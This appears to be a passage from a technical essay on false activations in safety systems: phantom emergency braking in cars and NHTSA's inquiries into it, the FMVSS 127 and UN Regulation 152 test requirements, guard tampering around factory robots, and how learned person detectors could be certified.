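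The document doesn't give hours of use, so the rate can only be estimated. If each car was driven 400 hours a year for four and a half years, there was roughly one report per 48,000 hours. That is close to the limit of one false braking in 40,000 hours in the earlier worked example from ISO 21448. The true rate was almost certainly higher, because many drivers don't report such events and the assistance was on for only part of those hours.

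NHTSA identified no crashes and closed the inquiry without any action by Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The cars stayed in their lanes, did not stop completely and kept enough distance from the vehicle behind to avoid a collision. In terms of the harm formula, the false activations were frequent but P(no recovery) was low. By the rule of three, no crashes in 25,900 independent reports would mean fewer than one crash in about 8,600. Drivers are more likely to report a crash than a fright, so the bias in the reports probably makes the absence of crashes more convincing.

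The agency added that closing the inquiry did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect. Tesla's data partly matched its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, as one would expect if the radar had been overriding some of the cameras' mistakes. Tesla released software changes in February and March 2022, and incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026. Complaints had also risen and fallen with news coverage, so the decline can't all be credited to the software.

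### False emergency braking with reported crashes

Honda's case looks worse. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded an inquiry into unexpected emergency braking in about three million vehicles, including the Accord and CR-V (Carrier Management, 2024). The agency had 2,876 reports from all sources, with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Of these reports, 1,294 were complaints made directly to NHTSA, and 31 of those alleged a crash.

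About 1.6% of the Honda vehicles with a report had a crash. At that proportion, Tesla's 3,547 vehicles would have had about 58 crashes instead of none. The difference may arise because emergency braking is designed to brake hard and late, so a false activation slows the vehicle more and leaves the driver less time to override it. But the crashes are alleged, and the two agency documents may not count reports in the same way.

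Honda suggested that some customers did not adequately understand the automatic braking system and its limits. Many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. If the braking was normal, the car met its specification and the problem falls under ISO 21448 instead of ISO 26262, but the driver behind is in the same danger either way. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes the same pattern and opened the second stage of an inquiry into 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. Three of its 475 reports alleged a crash.

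A civil case over Honda's emergency braking system reached a jury in California in March 2026. *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told* (Varona, 2026) reports that the class had more than 100,000 drivers and that Honda's lawyer argued an imperfect system isn't defective under industry standards. The jury rejected the contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California consumer law, according to *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (Daily Journal, 2026). If a tolerable rate of false braking had been set in advance, both sides could have measured the system against it.

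Heavy trucks have the problem too. In 2025, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks that may misidentify an object and stop unexpectedly (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). By April 2026, the agency had 32 reports of such errors (*Information Request ID EA25006-01*, 2026). That is few for so many trucks, but a heavy truck that stops without cause on a fast road puts people in the vehicles behind it at serious risk.

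In 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because an update to its driver-assistance software could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking, although it knew of no resulting crashes. The fault came from a single known update, which probably made the decision to recall easier than in the Honda case, where many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking.

### What FMVSS 127 requires

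Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is the US rule on automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 and estimated that it would prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), the current text, applies to most vehicles built from September 2029.

The main tests check for missed detections. The car drives toward a dummy pedestrian, or toward a dummy vehicle that is stopped, moving slowly or braking, and must not touch it. When the dummy vehicle is stopped, the test speed can be from 10 to 80 km/h if nobody brakes, and from 70 to 100 km/h if a tester also brakes.

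Two further tests check for false activations. In one, the car approaches a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those road crews put over trenches. The plate is 2.4 metres by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, the car drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart, one in the lane on each side. In both tests, the car's peak added braking must be less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) above what the tester's own braking produces.

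Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, asked for a limit of zero because passengers can feel 0.25 g and it might distract the driver. NHTSA adopted the rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), where it replied that light automatic braking is hard to tell apart from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and that less than 0.25 g is unlikely to lead to a crash. This is reasonable for brief braking, but the limit applies only to peak deceleration, so a car could brake at 0.24 g for five seconds and lose 42 km/h without exceeding it.

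Some of the braking described in the Tesla complaints is below this limit and some is above it. Losing 10 mph in three seconds takes an average deceleration of 0.15 g, while losing 20 mph in one second takes about 0.9 g. The limit covers any braking the vehicle applies by itself, and testers may leave cruise control in any setting, so the harder phantom braking would fail the test if it happened at the plate.

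### Two scenarios and a rate

Neither false-activation test measures how often a car will brake falsely in ordinary driving. A single clean run shows, at 95% confidence, only that the car brakes for fewer than 95% of such plates. Ten clean runs would lower that bound to 26%. These figures assume independent runs, but a classifier that sees the same scene twice will usually give the same answer. Therefore, although one run reveals a good deal about how the car responds to that plate on that track, it reveals very little about the thousands of other things on a road that might trigger the brakes.

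The standard also leaves out several likely causes of false braking. Daylight tests exclude driving towards or away from a low sun. There is no rain or fog, the track has no bridges or overhead signs, and the road surface is uniform. These conditions make the crash tests repeatable but remove much of what causes camera and radar errors.

Carmakers and suppliers made similar objections before the rule was final. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, and the suppliers' association MEMA argued that two test scenarios add to the testing burden without indicating how likely false activations are on real roads. Another suppliers' group, ASC, said that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test, and that current sensors no longer had the weaknesses the two scenarios were designed to find. Volkswagen and Hyundai questioned whether the scenarios resembled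 real driving.

NHTSA largely agreed about the limits of its tests, calling them "by no means comprehensive". It kept them as a minimum because steel plates had been a known problem for some sensors and a new design could bring the problem back. It said that being unable to test every situation was no reason to test none. The objectors had not suggested any additional tests.

That defence works for the tests as a check against known faults, but it leaves the rate of false braking to defect investigations. The agency warns in the rule that excessive false activations may count as a safety defect, but doesn't say how many are excessive. The Tesla and Honda inquiries show how slow this method is. The Tesla inquiry started from complaints and took more than four years.

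### Alternatives that NHTSA rejected

NHTSA considered replacing the two tests with a requirement that manufacturers keep documents showing they had followed a recognised process, such as ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, to suppress false braking. Volkswagen, MEMA and the supplier ZF supported this, and Volkswagen argued that development is the best time to deal with false positives. Mitsubishi objected that nobody can predict every false-positive scenario. FCA, now part of Stellantis, objected that a safety standard should set requirements for the vehicle, not for how its maker developed it. NHTSA said the documents would be useful but that it could demand them in an investigation anyway.

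The other alternative came closer to measuring a rate. Cars would have recorded key data whenever emergency braking reduced their speed by more than, for example, 20 km/h. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, supported recording, as did the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Bosch replied that a recorder can't determine whether the system's decision was reasonable. Volkswagen said that making that judgment would usually require camera images, which most current vehicles have no room to store.

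Even so, a count of hard braking events per million kilometres would have helped, because a car model that brakes hard ten times as often as similar cars probably has a false-activation problem. NHTSA left the question to a possible later revision of its rules on crash recorders.

### Avoiding every collision

Carmakers also argued that the crash tests would cause false braking. To avoid contact, a car has to start braking earlier, when a collision is less certain. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car at 40 km/h must start 0.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary object, and a car at 80 km/h must start 1.4 seconds before. In Honda's example, a road curves left, and a car parked on the right is straight ahead of an approaching car that is still far enough back.

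NHTSA answered that a well-designed system can work out the shape of the road, that the system receives more data as the vehicle gets closer, and that manufacturers can add redundant systems. It did not expect false activations from well-designed systems. This underrates the problem, since every detector has an ROC curve, and a better detector only shifts the trade-off between missed detections and false activations. But the agency was right that manufacturers can use better sensors instead of lowering the threshold.

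After the rule came out, carmakers petitioned the agency to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. A car braking from 80 km/h at 8 m/s² covers its last 10 km/h in about half a metre, so it could start braking only 0.02 seconds later. That is less than the 0.1 seconds between decisions for a classifier that makes ten a second. For pedestrians, the Alliance had earlier proposed allowing contact at up to 25 km/h in tests faster than 30 km/h. From 60 km/h, the car could then start braking three metres, or 0.18 seconds, later. This might prevent some false activations, but the car could hit a person at 25 km/h.

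The carmakers also asked that five successful runs out of seven count as a pass. NHTSA (2024) rejected both requests in November 2024. It cited rapid progress, with the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every IIHS run at 70 km/h rising from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year.

The standard is therefore lopsided, because a manufacturer has to avoid contact on any run at any speed in the range but has to withhold the brakes in only two scenes. Lowering the threshold for braking makes the first requirement easier to meet and may not make the second any harder. Annoyed customers, lawsuits and the threat of a recall push manufacturers the other way. NHTSA says that manufacturers of earlier safety technologies responded well to such pressure without specific rules.

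### UN Regulation 152

European countries, Japan and others use UN Regulation 152 for emergency braking in cars and vans. It differs from the US standard in several ways.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the target | never allowed | allowed at reduced speed in the faster tests |
| Repeat after a failed run | no | yes, within limits |
| False-braking scenarios | steel plate; gap between stationary cars | gap between stationary cars; later versions include curves and turns |
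| Off switch for the driver | not allowed, with narrow exceptions | allowed, but the system comes back on at the next start |
| Check before sale | manufacturer certifies its own cars | government authority approves the type |

The UN rule therefore puts less pressure on manufacturers to brake early. Its curve and turning scenarios also resemble Honda's example more closely than a steel plate test does. Porsche asked NHTSA to adopt the UN scenarios. The agency agreed that curves and turns are relevant real-world conditions but kept its own two tests.

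Regulation 152 also imposes a general duty to avoid automatic braking where a driver would see no collision coming. This duty covers far more situations than any list of tests. But it sets no numerical limit on false activations per hour or per kilometre, so an approval authority has to judge whether a system is good enough.

If a car brakes falsely every week, it matters whether the driver can turn the system off. A European driver can do so for each trip, but loses the system's protection. An American driver of a car built to FMVSS 127 will have no off switch. Effective recall stays high because the system stays on, but the driver and people in vehicles behind are exposed to whatever false-activation rate the manufacturer achieves.

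### The proposal to delay the US rule

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives missed detections as the reason. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency had been confident two years earlier, but its head now said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

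The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, and allowed 60 days for replies after formal publication. A rough calculation shows why these data matter. Americans drive about 5 trillion kilometres a year. If every car braked falsely once every 2 million kilometres, the limit in the ISO 21448 example, there would be 2.5 million false brakings a year. If one in 100 of these injured somebody, false braking would cause about as many injuries as the rule is meant to prevent. About 3% of the Honda reports involved an injury, but people report harmful events far more often than harmless ones, so the real share is probably much lower. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often cars brake falsely or how often false braking injures somebody.

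Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay". The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking and that the industry originally had more than five years to comply. It also opposes any weakening of the requirements and finds it hard to reconcile the delay with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

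The 90% figure is a poor guide to whether cars can pass the new tests. A week later, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that 20 manufacturers had completed a voluntary promise to fit emergency braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. But NHTSA notes that the promise covers only low speeds, while most deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph. A delay means more deaths if cars would otherwise have met the standard on time. If manufacturers would have met it by lowering thresholds, rear-end collisions would have offset some of the lives saved. The replies to the agency's request may show how large that offset would have been.

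### Protective stops in factories

Unlike a car that brakes suddenly, a robot arm that stops has no traffic behind it to run into it. The robot makes a protective stop when someone opens a gate or steps through a light curtain, which is a row of beams that detects anything crossing it. An emergency stop is a different function, which a person triggers by pressing a button.

Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brakes it the same way but leaves the power on while a monitor checks that nothing moves. After a category 2 stop the robot can usually resume within seconds, so a false activation is less disruptive.

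Even here, stopping can cause harm. When power is lost, a gripper may drop its load and a two-legged robot falls over. An arm that stops while pressing someone against a table keeps them trapped unless it can release them. For such machines, the designer has to define a safe state for each situation, as with the train in the burning tunnel.

Each performance level (PL) in ISO 13849, the machine-control standard, covers a range of dangerous failures per hour.

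| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, used to set one default for safety functions: performance level d (PL d), with a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition sets requirements function by function. PL d remains the usual level for robots that are strong or fast enough to injure people, and a class of small, slow and weak robots can use lower levels for some functions. As with the bands in IEC 61508, these levels cover only failures to stop, so a robot that stops needlessly twenty times a shift can still meet PL d.

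### Defeated guards

Workers who lose time to needless stops have a reason to disable the guard. They tape down a switch, leave a spare key in the interlock or bridge two wires. In a survey published in 2006, HVBG, the federation of German accident insurers, estimated that workers had defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. It linked about a quarter of machine accidents to such tampering.

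These figures are twenty-year-old estimates from people who deal with workplace safety, and they cover one industry in one country. They also don't isolate false activations, because workers gave other motives, such as working faster, seeing the workpiece better, or setting up a machine that won't move with its door open. The survey is good evidence that workers commonly defeat guards, but weak evidence about how many needless stops lead them to do it. A factory could find out by logging stops and inspecting the guards on the same machines.

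Even rare tampering outweighs the failure rates in the table. Suppose people reach into a robot's area ten times an hour and someone disables the guard for one eight-hour shift in a working year of 2,000 hours. The guard is then off 0.4% of the time, and people enter unprotected 0.04 times an hour on average, which is 40,000 times the upper limit for PL d. Moving from PL d to PL e would make no noticeable difference, but halving the number of needless stops might.

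Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, designers should reduce workers' motive to defeat an interlock as well as their opportunity. The standard includes a method for checking, task by task, whether the machine would be easier to use without its guard. Letting a robot move slowly with the gate open during set-up, while the worker holds an enabling switch, removes one of the main reasons to defeat the interlock.

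### Learned person detection as a safety function

A laser scanner, a common safety sensor around robots, stops the machine for anything it detects in its zone, whether a person, a pallet or a cloud of dust. Its mistakes are therefore mostly false activations. A camera with a trained classifier could stop the machine only for people, which would remove many needless stops but add a new kind of missed detection, in which the classifier mistakes a person for something else.

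Performance levels describe failures of the control system, so they don't cover cases where a camera is working properly but misses a person. Separate standards cover detection by conventional sensors, partly through tests with objects such as a dark cylinder that reflects very little light. No set of test objects represents everyone a classifier might have to detect, including people who are crouching, carrying a box or half hidden behind a pillar.

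Suppose a manufacturer nevertheless applies the PL d limit to every missed person. With ten entries an hour, the detector may miss at most one entry in ten million. By the rule of three, demonstrating this requires 30 million entries without a miss, or about 340 years at one robot. A detector that misses 1% of entries is 100,000 times over the limit. The detector makes many decisions about each person, but its errors come in runs, and waiting for more decisions requires a larger detection zone. Safety standards assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second, so each extra 0.2 seconds adds 32 centimetres to the distance at which the robot must react. A larger zone also detects more people who are only passing.

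European law allows learned safety functions. However, the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". Machines with such functions built in need the same assessment for those systems. A manufacturer can't certify them itself, even if it follows every relevant standard.

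The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term plainly covers a detector that keeps learning in the factory, but a manufacturer could argue that it excludes a model whose parameters are fixed before sale. That argument would make little difference for a person detector, because devices that detect people are on a second list. Manufacturers can assess their own products on that list only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Without such a standard for learned detection, a fixed model also needs independent assessment.

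A learned detector may serve as a safety function if an assessor accepts the evidence for it, but that evidence is difficult to produce. The technical report TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no pass criterion. Designers can avoid the problem by using the classifier only to slow the robot or change its path when someone approaches, and relying on an ordinary scanner to stop it. The scanner still stops the robot if the classifier misses someone. When the classifier is right, the person may never reach the scanner's zone, so the robot can keep working.
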